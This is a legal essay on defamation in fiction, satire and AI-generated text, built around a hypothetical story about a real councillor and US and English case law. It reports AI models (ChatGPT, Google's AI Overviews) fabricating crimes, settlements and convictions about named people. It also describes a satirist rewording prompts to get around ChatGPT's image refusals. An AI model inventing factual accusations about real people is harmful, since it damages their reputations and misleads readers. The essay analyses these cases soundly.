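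Hilden accepts that this argument fails if some readers could reasonably take the work as nonfiction, for example an unlabelled story in a magazine full of factual articles. The argument therefore depends on *CSI* viewers knowing they are watching fiction, and doesn't show that fiction in general cannot defame. It also helped the network that anyone who looked up the real Melinda Tamkin would find her alive. A California appeals court threw out the Tamkins' suit in 2011 because it found that viewers wouldn't reasonably take the characters for them.

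### A novelist always knows the scene is false

Bindrim had accepted that he was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. That is difficult in an ordinary libel case because the writer usually believed what she wrote. But Mitchell had been at the session and knew what Bindrim had said to the minister, and she wrote something else. The court treated that as enough to show actual malice.

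Goodale called the result a riddle. An author who calls her book a novel admits that its events are untrue, which leaves the plaintiff hardly anything to prove about the author's state of mind. Anyone who writes fiction from experience would meet the standard for malice. The dissenting judge in *Bindrim* objected that the majority had inferred malice merely because the book was fiction. Oddly, an author who changes more details to protect somebody's identity is also knowingly writing more falsehoods about that person.

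The sensible fix is to hold a novelist at fault if she knew that readers would take an invented scene as fact about a real person, or recklessly ignored that risk. Goodale suggested a rule close to this, under which plaintiffs must show extreme recklessness in the use of living people as characters. Similar reasoning helped the makers of *The Wolf of Wall Street* when a former colleague of the film's main subject sued over a character who resembled him. He lost in 2020 because the film-makers had thought of the character as a composite and had no reason to expect viewers to see a real man.

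The *Baby Reindeer* ruling also fits this approach. Judge Klausner saw evidence of possible malice in Netflix's decision to call the series true when the play it came from made a weaker claim. He also relied on a Sunday Times report that Netflix had insisted on calling the series true despite Gadd's concerns. Hervey wondered how a newspaper article, which is normally hearsay, had become evidence, so the report may be treated differently at trial.

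The choice between the two readings of *Bindrim* matters a great deal for version A. The user knew that Ellison had taken no bribe, since he had asked the AI to invent one. On a literal reading, that knowledge establishes malice, even if he wrote the story for a friend who knew it was invented. On the better reading, it matters whether he expected people in Pellbrook to believe the story.

### Changing one thing at a time in the Ellison story

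Version A could appear as a Facebook post titled "The Envelope". The post would name Mara Ellison, the town and the audit, and nothing on the page would indicate whether it is fiction.

There is little doubt that the scene identifies Mara Ellison. A shared name wasn't enough to establish identification for Bertha Aguilar or the psychiatrist, but only one person named Mara Ellison is on Pellbrook council with a contract under review. Fiction about live news will nearly always identify its subject this clearly, because it is meant to be about a recognisable person.

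It is harder to decide whether the story states a fact. The title and narration sound like a short story, and a newspaper would have attributed the arrest to somebody. But the audit is real, as a resident can confirm by looking it up, and an arrest could plausibly have followed. Viewers in the Tamkins' case could see that Melinda was alive, whereas Ellison's neighbours can see nothing that contradicts the story. The problem is worse with recent news than with an old scandal, because people don't yet know how events will turn out. A judge would probably leave the question to a jury.

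Calling her Maria Elliott gives readers a small hint that the events are invented, but it changes little while the town, the office and the audit stay the same. *Bindrim* suggests that a new hair colour wouldn't help much either. Moving the story to another town and replacing the contract with a parking dispute would bring it much closer to *Primary Colors*, and Ellison would probably lose, but the story would then hardly be fiction about live news.

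**Plausibility.** If the contractor pays Ellison with the moon, which she hides in her garage, *Pring* protects the story. Protection is less certain if an envelope of cash floats across the room into her handbag, because a cash payment is possible. A court that followed the majority in *Pring* might protect the story because envelopes can't float, but a resident could easily read the scene as a colourful way of saying that she took the money. A story is safer the more its absurd details replace the accusation instead of embellishing it.

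Ellison's case becomes much stronger if the story is formatted as news, with the title "Councillor Mara Ellison ARRESTED", a date and a picture of a police car. The story then has several signs of reporting and lacks the main signs of fiction. This is close to Hilden's example of the unlabelled story in a factual magazine, and a Facebook feed mixes news and stories far more thoroughly than any magazine. A publisher who chose that format would also find it hard to claim that he hadn't expected anyone to believe the story.

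A disclaimer's effect depends on where it is and what it says. A post might begin, "Mara Ellison is a real councillor. Nobody has accused her of taking a bribe, and the arrest in this story is invented." Few courts would then find it reasonable to read the story as fact. A disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental does much less, because readers can see that it isn't true. A warning that AI "can make mistakes" is no more effective.

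Placement matters as well. If Netflix's notice at the end of every *Baby Reindeer* episode couldn't outweigh a five-word claim of truth at the start, a notice that appears for one second before a half-hour video shouldn't count for much. But a closing notice might be enough for a story that doesn't explicitly claim to be true, particularly if the story also looks like fiction, as the Saturday Evening Post's did partly because of its cartoons.

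### If Pellbrook were in England

English law would help Ellison in some ways. The defendant would have to prove that the accusation was true. She wouldn't have to show actual malice, although a defendant who reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest may have a defence. But under the Defamation Act 2013 she would have to show that the story had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation.

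Whether a story identifies a real person depends little on what the writer intended. In 1908 a newspaper ran a humorous sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The paper said it had made him up. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister, won £1,750. The House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910) because people who knew him could reasonably think the sketch was about him.

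English courts also give weight to disclaimers that readers are likely to see. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid printed pictures of two soap-opera actors' faces on other people's naked bodies. The article explained that the pictures came from a computer game that used the actors' faces without their consent. The actors argued that many readers look only at headlines and pictures. They lost because the House of Lords held that an ordinary reader would read the article too. One judge warned that an explanation hidden further down the page might not have protected the newspaper.

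A film's claim to be true can still matter. *The Lost King*, about the search for Richard III's remains, opens with a statement that it is based on a true story. In 2024 the High Court found that its portrayal of Richard Taylor, a former university official, had a defamatory meaning, and the film-makers later settled. The film used Taylor's real name, as version A does with Ellison, so nobody had to argue about whom the character represented.

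## Satire and parody of current events

Penthouse escaped liability because its story depicted levitation, which is plainly impossible. Satire of the news seldom includes anything so obviously unreal. It uses real names and recent events, and it often imitates a news report closely enough to fool people until they notice the joke.

Satire uses wit to criticise something foolish or vicious, and parody closely imitates the style of a person or a work for comic effect or ridicule. Judge Rogers (2013), in *Farah, et al. v. Esquire Magazine, et al*, took both definitions from standard reference books. The two often overlap. A story in which Councillor Ellison demands an audit of the council's biscuits would be satire. If it copied the layout and stiff prose of the Pellbrook minutes, it would also be parody.

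Version A of the Ellison story, in which she takes a bribe, is neither satire nor parody, because it accuses her of something she didn't do and contains no joke. Calling it satire afterwards, as one of the Dutch video producers did with his election polls, wouldn't make it satire.

### Why the law protects ridicule

People have long expected public figures to tolerate ridicule, and have long worried that ridicule does real damage. Aristophanes mocked Socrates in *The Clouds* in 423 BC. *Nine Characters in Search of an Author*, Blumstein's article on defamation and fiction, recalls two accounts of what followed. In Plutarch's, Socrates takes the play as he would teasing at a drinking party. In Plato's, the playwright's slander helped bring about the charge for which Athens executed Socrates 24 years later.

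American judges protect ridicule mainly for the sake of political debate. In a 1986 dissent in the case that became *Hustler v. Falwell*, one federal judge wrote that satire "tears down facades, deflates stuffed shirts, and unmasks hypocrisy" (quoted in Penrod, 2004, *Texas high court finds strong protection for satire, parody*).

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a fake advertisement inside its front cover about Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator. It copied the layout of real Campari ads in which celebrities discussed their "first time", meaning their first taste of the liqueur. In the fake ad's invented interview, Falwell describes drunken incest with his mother. Small print at the bottom warned readers not to take the ad seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction.

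Falwell sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt, for invasion of privacy, libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts about Falwell, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress, half of it as punishment. An appeals court upheld the award because it considered the ad outrageous enough, whether or not it stated any facts.

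That would have given public figures an easy way around libel law. Someone who couldn't show that a parody was believable could still have collected damages because it was cruel.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in 1988. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that juries have no objective way to measure "outrageousness", so they might punish jokes they disliked. He also pointed out that political cartoonists often mean to hurt, as Thomas Nast did when he repeatedly attacked New York's corrupt "Boss" Tweed. Rehnquist called the Hustler ad a poor relation of that work, but he doubted that any principle could separate the two. Public figures and officials who sue over such a caricature therefore have to show that it contains a false statement of fact, made with actual malice.

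Flynt won even though he had testified that he wanted to settle a score and "assassinate" Falwell's integrity.

*Falwell* leaves open what happens when people believe a parody, because the justices accepted the jury's finding that the ad wasn't believable. The ad was also labeled as a parody.

### The six-year-old in handcuffs

In October 1999 Darlene Whitten, a judge in Denton County, Texas, ordered a 13-year-old boy detained over a Halloween story about shooting a teacher and two classmates. He had written it for a school assignment and received full marks. He spent five days in custody, and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, then declined to prosecute.

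Two weeks after the detention order, the weekly *Dallas Observer* published "Stop the madness", which reported that Whitten had now jailed a six-year-old girl for a book report on the picture book *Where the Wild Things Are*. Both the girl and the arrest were fictional. The paper attributed invented quotations to officials under their real names and illustrated the article with a photograph of a staff member's daughter. The piece ran in the "News" section without a label.

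Many people believed the satire. Readers posted complaints on the paper's website demanding that both officials lose their jobs. Others, including people in the news media, contacted the two and called their conduct "sickening" and "stupid", according to Justice Gardner (2002) in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks*. The Vindicator's *High court* reports that the officials' lawyer, who was also Whitten's husband, claimed that even lawyers, professors and other journalists had believed it.

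Whitten and Isaacks sued for libel. A trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and in 2002 an appeals court agreed that a reasonable reader might take the article as fact. Gardner, who wrote the opinion, had good reason to think so, since a similar case had just happened in the same town and the article quoted the people a reporter would have phoned. A column beside the article also noted that its author had won an award for news reporting.

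The Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2004. In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks*, Justice Jefferson listed the clues that a careful reader would notice. In the article, court officers shackle the six-year-old girl because of a disciplinary record that includes "sitting on her feet". The judge calls for "panic and overreaction", a religious group has the initials GOOF, and the girl defends Salinger and Twain. The Observer was also irreverent and had published spoofs before, including safety tips for rail passengers such as "share your ammo". Since the real detention had been widely reported, readers could see what the article was making fun of.

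Jefferson accepted that some people always miss the joke. In a footnote he described how a Beijing newspaper had repeated a story from the satirical publication The Onion, in which Congress threatens to leave Washington unless it gets a Capitol with a retractable roof. But the test depends on how a reasonable reader, who reads past the first few paragraphs, would understand the piece, not on how actual readers understood it.

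Several judges had read the whole article and concluded that a reasonable reader might believe it. This is a little awkward for the Observer's argument, because judges read carefully when they have a case to decide. The Supreme Court of Texas transcript, mistitled *New York Times v. Isaacks* (2004), records an exchange about the argument's limits. One justice asked about satire so obscure that perhaps one person in a thousand gets it, and the Observer's lawyer conceded that this could decide the matter.

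Jefferson also ruled that the officials would have lost even if the article had been believable. The actual malice standard poses the same problem for satirists as for novelists, and his answer was close to Goodale's. He asked whether the publisher knew that readers could reasonably take the article as fact, or recklessly ignored that possibility.

The evidence on this point came from the writer, Rose Farley, and her editors. Farley said she and an editor had discussed whether to fool readers or let them in on the joke. They chose to let them in, and she said that was why she had picked such a young child and added the shackles and GOOF. The following week the paper ran a column explaining that the story was a joke and calling the people who had believed it "cerebrally challenged". Jefferson thought the column was crude but counted it in the paper's favour because it cleared up the confusion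 quickly.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that this left the Texas ruling in place without endorsing it. Penrod interviewed a legal scholar who thought that satire has more protection in the United States than in England or Australia.

### The book that nobody pulped

In May 2011 Joseph Farah's company published a book by Jerome Corsi that falsely claimed Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Three weeks earlier, Obama had released his long-form birth certificate, which showed that he was born in Hawaii.

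The day after the book came out, Esquire's politics blog announced that Farah was pulping all 200,000 copies and offering refunds. He had no such plans. About 90 minutes later Esquire added an update "for those who didn't figure it out yet", explaining that the post was satire.

Farah and Corsi sued for more than $120 million. They alleged that news organisations contacted Farah to confirm the story, customers asked for refunds, and some bookshops took the book off their shelves or never put it out. The trial court dismissed the suit before anyone tested these allegations, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2013.

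Rogers reasoned that people who read a politics blog would know about Farah's campaign. To believe the post, they would have to think that he had abandoned the book overnight because of a document released three weeks earlier. The post also credited Corsi with an invented book about a "Great Moon Landing Cover-Up", and quoted a source who swore far more than sources usually do in news reports. Farah had recognised the post as a parody, though he thought it was a poor one.

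Rogers added that a court should consider what a reasonable reader would think "after time for reflection", not only the reader's first reaction. She mentioned a fictitious news story by Benjamin Franklin about the trial of an unmarried mother, which newspapers in England and America reprinted as fact.

The customers who wanted refunds had presumably bought the book because they agreed with it, so many of them were probably not regular readers of Esquire's blog. Rogers judged the post mainly by its intended audience. That standard seems fair for a magazine with regular readers, but the intended audience of a Facebook post is hard to identify once strangers have shared it a few thousand times.

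Both publishers also had advantages that a satirist writing about Ellison would lack. Esquire's readers could compare the story with years of Farah's public statements, but few readers know enough about Ellison to recognize what she would never do. The Observer exaggerated something Whitten had really done, while Ellison has only signed a contract. A story in which the auditors arrest and question her fountain pen would make fun of the audit, and the publisher would have a good chance under *Isaacks*. But a story in which she takes a bribe wouldn't exaggerate anything that happened.

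### The case for AI satire

Satire of the news has to appear while people still remember the events, and drawing or filming it takes skill and money. AI removes much of the need for both. A Pellbrook resident who can't draw could publish a cartoon about the council on the night of the meeting. Television networks have long been able to ridicule politicians within days, and it is hard to see why residents of small towns shouldn't be able to as well. If ridicule is good for political debate, it is probably good that more people can produce it.

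Scott Rettberg, who leads a research project on digital storytelling at the University of Bergen, satirises American politics in *Republicans in Love*, which has about 100 pairs of one-line texts and AI-generated images. *Extending Digital Narrative with AI, Games, Chatbots, and XR* (Harder, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) includes his account of the work. In one text, "Republicans in love" are at the president's desk, angry about the news and eating greasy cheeseburgers, in the style of Caravaggio. In another, they realise that the guests they invited to tour the Capitol have come to overthrow democracy, in the style of Picasso's *Guernica*.

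Each text is also the prompt that produced the image, and Rettberg publishes the two together, so viewers can see what he asked for and what the system added. This is rare in AI-generated fiction about the news.

Moderation later made this harder. When he asked ChatGPT for Republicans overseeing a deportation operation at a hardware store while preparing for a monster truck rally, it drew a crude cartoon but refused to make it more realistic, citing content policies meant to prevent deceptive images. To comment on the near-elimination of the US foreign aid agency, he had to ask for wild dogs closing in on aid workers. Because that prompt doesn't mention politics, viewers can no longer use it to work out what the picture is about, and they lose one of the clues that it is satire.

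Rettberg finds the work cathartic, but he doubts that the project will change many minds in such a divided country. He notes that Trump's supporters use the same tools to mock migrants and other groups.

*Republicans in Love* is also an easier case than most fiction about ongoing news. It mostly ridicules a party, through scenes nobody would mistake for news photographs, and doesn't accuse a named councillor of a crime. It shows that someone can make real satire with these systems, but not that most of their output about the news is satire.

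### A satirist that intends nothing

One could argue that a language model can't write satire, because satire criticises something and criticism needs somebody who disapproves. A model predicts likely words and, on the usual view, doesn't disapprove of anything. Its joke about Ellison would then be only a false statement in the style of a joke.

Rettberg supplies the disapproval in his satire, since he chose the target and wrote the texts. He calls the process "cyborg authorship" because both a person and a machine shape the result, but he doesn't regard the machine as a second consciousness with views of its own. People can make satire with a tool that has no views, as they do when they use a camera to make a satirical film.

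The comparison with a camera is limited because newer image systems rewrite the prompt. Rettberg once asked ChatGPT for an abstract modernist painting of Republicans competing with rats to spread pestilence. ChatGPT expanded this into a long description for the image generator and specified that the tone should be "dark and satirical", though Rettberg hadn't used either word. It correctly identified the genre, but the criticism of Republicans came from Rettberg.

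A user who makes a vague request contributes less to the result. Suppose he asks for "something funny about the Pellbrook audit" and the model writes a sketch in which Ellison hides banknotes in the council's teapot. He wanted ridicule but never decided to accuse her of theft. If he reads the sketch, sees what it implies and posts it anyway, he has adopted it, much as an editor adopts a cartoon by printing it. The intent is still his, although he formed it after the sketch was written.

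It is harder to say who is satirizing a politician when nobody reads the sketch before it is posted. A producer might set up software that picks a politician each morning, writes a script and posts the video. He intends the software to joke about somebody, but that probably doesn't make him the satirist of the particular politician it picks, since he may never have heard of her. Viewers may still find the video funny and even see a point in it.

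In version B or C, the user can't defend the story by citing his intent, because he never asked for an invented arrest. If he calls it satire after Ellison complains, he is claiming an intent that nobody had at the time.

Courts can often avoid the puzzle because they first ask how a reader would understand the work. Blumstein points out that defamation law judges novelists and reporters alike by whether they stated something false, though their aims are quite different. The same test applies whether a person or a program wrote the sketch. If no reasonable reader could take the teapot as fact, Ellison's claim fails, even if the producer hated her. *Falwell* protected a publisher with terrible motives, so a lack of motives shouldn't rule out protection.

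Starting with the text is also more practical. A judge can read a sketch in a few minutes, while finding out what somebody was thinking may take months of document requests and interviews under oath. Blumstein argues that this expense itself discourages people from publishing.

Intent matters only if the sketch is believable, because Ellison then has to prove actual malice. Farley could explain why she had chosen a six-year-old and ankle shackles. The model can't give evidence like that, and a user who accepted its first draft may have nothing to explain. His prompt might help him if he wrote "make it so absurd that nobody could believe it", but "make it look like a real arrest" would help Ellison.

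### When a clip loses the joke

Jefferson refused to judge "Stop the madness" by its opening paragraphs, because a reader who stops there has chosen not to see the rest. Someone who receives an eight-second clip has not made that choice, because there is nothing more to see.

A two-minute video might show a brass band delivering a bribe to Ellison, who complains that the tuba is out of tune and then says, "Fine, I took the money." Under the whole-work approach, the person who made the video should be safe, because no reasonable viewer of the full version would believe it. But a clip of only the last five words, in a realistic copy of her voice, is a fake confession. Whoever cut the clip has made a new work with a quite different meaning, and would have trouble defending it by pointing to jokes the clip leaves out.

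A work can lose its context even if nobody edits it. Regular readers of the Observer knew its tone, and those of Esquire's blog knew it published spoofs. Those clues disappear when somebody copies the text elsewhere, as happened to Franklin's story long before social media.

A prominent recent example is a video about Kamala Harris that Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", posted in July 2024, during her presidential campaign. The narration uses an AI copy of Harris's voice and has her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire", which she had not done in reality. Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without the label, to a far larger audience. Most people probably realised the line was fake because it was so absurd, but a milder invented remark would have been much harder to recognise as fake.

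### Laws on synthetic depictions

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned the Harris video and in September 2024 signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI depictions of candidates in election messages and allowed satire only with a prominent disclaimer. AB 2655 required large online platforms to deal with such material when users reported it. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing. His lawyers, who approve of the result, describe the case in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

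A federal court blocked AB 2839 that October and ruled against it in August 2025 on free-speech grounds. The court found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test. The law failed because it restricted far more speech than was needed to protect elections, when California could have relied on fact-checking and replies. The law also let people sue even if they had not been injured themselves.

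The court upheld no part of AB 2839, despite its disclaimer provision for satire. Kohls's lawyers said the disclaimer would have been too large to fit on his videos, and the court agreed that forcing satirists to add it would "kill the joke". The court also found the law too vague, since California couldn't say whether the Harris video itself was illegal.

The court ruled against AB 2655 on different grounds, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law under which online services are not treated as the publisher of content that others provide. That ruling concerns platforms, and the court didn't have to decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025. In March 2026, Kohls's side filed a brief that defended the Section 230 ruling and added free-speech arguments. As of May 2026, his lawyers had reported no decision.

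Another state law fared similarly in court in September 2026. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new law on AI deepfakes in elections. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

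The European Union requires notices instead of banning the depictions. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has to disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, the maker only has to disclose that the work contains such material, and can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it, for example in the credits. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI companies more time to meet a separate duty to mark their output so that software can detect it, but it did not propose changing the date for deepfake notices.

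The word "evidently" is a problem because it favors satire that hardly needs a label. A video of Ellison and the brass band would qualify for the lighter duty, but a deadpan parody of a council announcement might not, because it is meant to look real at first. A prominent notice would also damage that kind of parody the most.

Article 50 would also do little about the written Ellison story, since the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video. A separate rule covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception where a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An openly fictional story would probably fall outside that rule. Even where a notice is compulsory, it has to disclose only that AI made the content, not that the arrest never happened.

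Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks the EU has aimed at "a threat that never really materialized". In August 2026, after Anthropic explained how it would watermark its models' text, he argued that the burden would fall mostly on people who use AI properly. For satire, the Californian court's worry about killing the joke seems more serious than the burden of a watermark, which readers can't see.

### Whether a label ruins the joke

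The Onion made the best-known argument against labels in a 2022 brief to the U.S. Supreme Court. The brief supported Anthony Novak, whom police in Parma, Ohio, had arrested for running a Facebook page that parodied theirs. A jury acquitted him, and he then tried to sue the city and the officers. The Onion argued that parody works by briefly fooling readers, who take the imitation seriously, notice that something is wrong, and laugh partly at having been taken in. A label at the top prevents readers from being fooled at all. The brief uses the same method, opening with the obviously false claim that The Onion has 4.3 trillion daily readers.

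The Court declined to hear Novak's case in 2023, so it never ruled on the argument. The facts also didn't fit the argument neatly, because Novak had deleted comments saying his page was fake, which in effect removed labels that other people had added.

The argument is convincing as an account of deadpan parody. "Stop the madness" would have been a weaker piece with "SATIRE" above the headline. But a label can be small or come later. Hustler put its warning in small print, and the ad isn't generally remembered as a joke ruined by it. The Observer changed the heading on its online version to "satire" after realising that some readers had believed the article. By then its regular readers had already enjoyed the joke, and later visitors were less likely to know what sort of paper it was.

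Garrett and his colleagues also found that the satire label worked well, which supports the case for labels. Kohls had labelled his own video before any law required it. He objected to the state's attempt to dictate the label's size, which a satirist can reasonably do while still using a label.

The Onion's argument also assumes that readers will notice something wrong, such as a claim to have 4.3 trillion readers. Version A contains nothing like that. It also has no joke for a label to interrupt, so a producer who objects to a label is probably worried about losing the viewers who think the arrest happened.

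## Who is at fault when a machine writes the falsehood

Even if a court agrees that readers would take the story about Ellison as fact, she still has to prove that somebody was at fault. In version A, the user is the obvious candidate, having chosen the bribe. In version B, the user asked for the council news and the model added the crime. The company behind the model could truthfully say that nobody on its staff had heard of Ellison or read the sentence.

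American judges have begun to address that reply in suits over false answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI products. Those answers were presented as fact, so some of the judges' reasoning needs adjusting before it applies to fiction.

### Negligence and actual malice

A publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher would. A newspaper that reports Ellison's arrest without phoning the police is probably negligent, even if its editor sincerely believed the report. Actual malice requires that the editor knew the report was false or recklessly printed it despite serious doubts. An editor who lazily trusts a bad source is careless, but she doesn't act with actual malice.

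The U.S. Supreme Court introduced the harder standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had won $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement that contained small errors about the police. The justices thought that people who argue about public affairs will always get some facts wrong, and that they would stop criticising officials if any mistake could ruin them. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, who can usually answer a false claim in the press more easily than other people can.

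Public figures also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil claims require (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). If the defendant is a company, they must show what the particular people responsible for the publication knew.

If the contractor in the same story is a private person, he might have to show only negligence. He could therefore win a case that Ellison would lose over the same sentence.

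### A writer with no beliefs

On the usual view, a language model has no beliefs, so it can't know that a sentence is false or doubt that it's true. Its engineers know that it sometimes produces falsehoods, but they have no beliefs about Ellison. An editor likewise knows that tomorrow's paper will probably contain an error somewhere, but nobody would accuse that editor of knowingly printing a falsehood. It seems to follow that no person had the state of mind that actual malice requires, and that nobody is at fault.

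This argument is persuasive about actual malice but weak about negligence. A manufacturer can be careless in designing a car's brakes, even though brakes have no beliefs. To decide whether a company was negligent, a court compares what its staff did with what reasonable people would have done, so it doesn't need to find that the machine had a state of mind.

Even for actual malice, the argument has the odd result that a publisher would be safer from a lawsuit if it stopped checking its stories. A publisher with human editors might be liable because one of them had doubts about a story. If it replaced them all with software, nobody would be left to have doubts.

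People who sue over AI text have looked for a human to blame. They can blame the engineers for releasing a system that makes things up, the company's staff for ignoring a complaint, or whoever published the text without checking it.

### Releasing a system that makes things up

Mark Walters hosts a syndicated radio show and campaigns for gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men had ties to. ChatGPT falsely answered that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up, and he never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI in 2023.

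The Gwinnett County Superior Court let the suit continue in January 2024, but its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* contains no reasons. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case without a trial because the undisputed evidence gave Walters no way to win.

Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes much of Cason's order. She found no defamatory statement, no fault and no damages, any one of which would have ended the case. Walters had admitted under questioning that the answer did him no actual harm. Goldman, a law professor, thinks he should have dropped the suit at that point.

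Her finding that the answer didn't state facts depended heavily on who had read it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists four facts behind the finding: ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the document he was asking about, OpenAI's terms of use mentioned inaccuracies, Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, and he soon recognised the answer as a fabrication.

Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person wouldn't unleash "a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others", according to ABA Journal. Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Walters's rule would amount to strict liability, which is liability without fault. Under it, she wrote, a company could not operate a model like ChatGPT without being liable for every error, no matter how careful it was.

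She also treated Walters as a public figure, partly because about 1.2 million people listened to each 15-minute segment of his show, and she found no actual malice. An expert for OpenAI had described the company's efforts to prevent such errors as "industry-leading", and Walters offered nothing to contradict that.

The careless-design argument is stronger than this result suggests. Cason rejected the idea that releasing a fallible model is negligent in itself. But she did not have to weigh OpenAI's precautions against contrary evidence, because Walters had identified none showing what a reasonable company would have done differently. Another plaintiff could bring test results showing that rival models produce unsupported answers less often, or an expert who could name an easy check that would have caught the error. Goldman sees a difficulty even then, because a company as dominant as OpenAI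 more or less sets the industry standard that a court would apply to it.

OpenAI's evidence about reducing hallucinations would hardly matter in version A, because the model made no mistake when it wrote the story about a bribe that the user requested. Ellison would have to argue that a careful company would have designed its service to refuse to write believable stories about crimes by real councillors, or to put a notice inside the story. Cason's reply to Walters still applies to the broadest form of that argument. A company that offers a story generator knows that some users will write about their neighbours, but this knowledge alone wouldn't make it negligent.

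### Customers who cancelled

Riehl recognized that ChatGPT's answer was false, but some customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, apparently believed Google's. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued it.

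Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overview wrongly named it as a defendant in a real state lawsuit against several other solar companies, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025). An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results.

Wolf River sued in March 2025 and put its losses for the previous year at $24.7 million. Much of the argument since then has been about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, where companies like Google generally expect to do better. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had acted too late and sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. He did not rule on who was at fault.

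Wolf River's suit is a much better test of careless design than Walters's was. Wolf River says customers read the false claim, believed it and took their business elsewhere. It also won't need to prove actual malice if the court treats it as a private business. A jury could then consider whether a reasonable company would have checked that Wolf River was among the defendants before publishing a summary that said so.

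Evidence of this kind would be just as useful in a claim over fiction. If the Pellbrook contractor lost work because customers took version A as fact, those customers could testify about what they had read and why they believed it. He would still have to show who had been careless, and that might well be the user if the user had asked for an invented story.

### Ignoring a complaint

A complaint weakens a company's argument that it lacked the state of mind needed for fault, because somebody there now knows about the falsehood. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's advice to people thinking of suing, recommends looking for repeated false answers and proof that the company had already received a warning.

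Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, warned Google several times. In December 2023 he complained on X that its chatbot, Bard, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He complained publicly again that month, and in July and August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

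Robby Starbuck says Google's AI products produced 22 false statements about him in about two months, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not claim that any of them are true. He sued in October 2025, after settling a similar suit against Meta, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

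On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. Her ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Delaware also lets a claim proceed if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) treats that rule as unusually permissive. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

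Google objected that Starbuck hadn't revealed what was in his letters or shown that they reached the engineers. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached people who police the AI's output, and who could have acted but didn't. She wouldn't assume that the legal department had no part in that work, since managing an AI product is a team effort.

A letter that arrived on 12 August could alert Google to a false claim that its AI had already made and would repeat on 14 August, but not to one that the AI had not yet generated. Starbuck's evidence will therefore be strongest for repeated claims. The letters' contents, which Adams had not seen, should show how many claims were repeated.

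Two of Starbuck's other allegations came from the AI's output. He says its responses included admissions that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling the AI unreliable while relying on it. Adams called the engineering theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before either side had gathered evidence. Both admissions could easily be hallucinations too, because a chatbot can produce a confession, even one with a very precise number, when a user keeps asking for one.

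James Keene's case also depends on complaints. While in prison, Keene helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The error resembles ChatGPT's mistake about Brian Hood, the whistleblower in the bribery scandal. Keene complained that month, and he says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

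Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google, Alleging AI Overviews Kept Making False* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of the suit proceed. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on certain subjects, so Keene must prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported the filing the next day.

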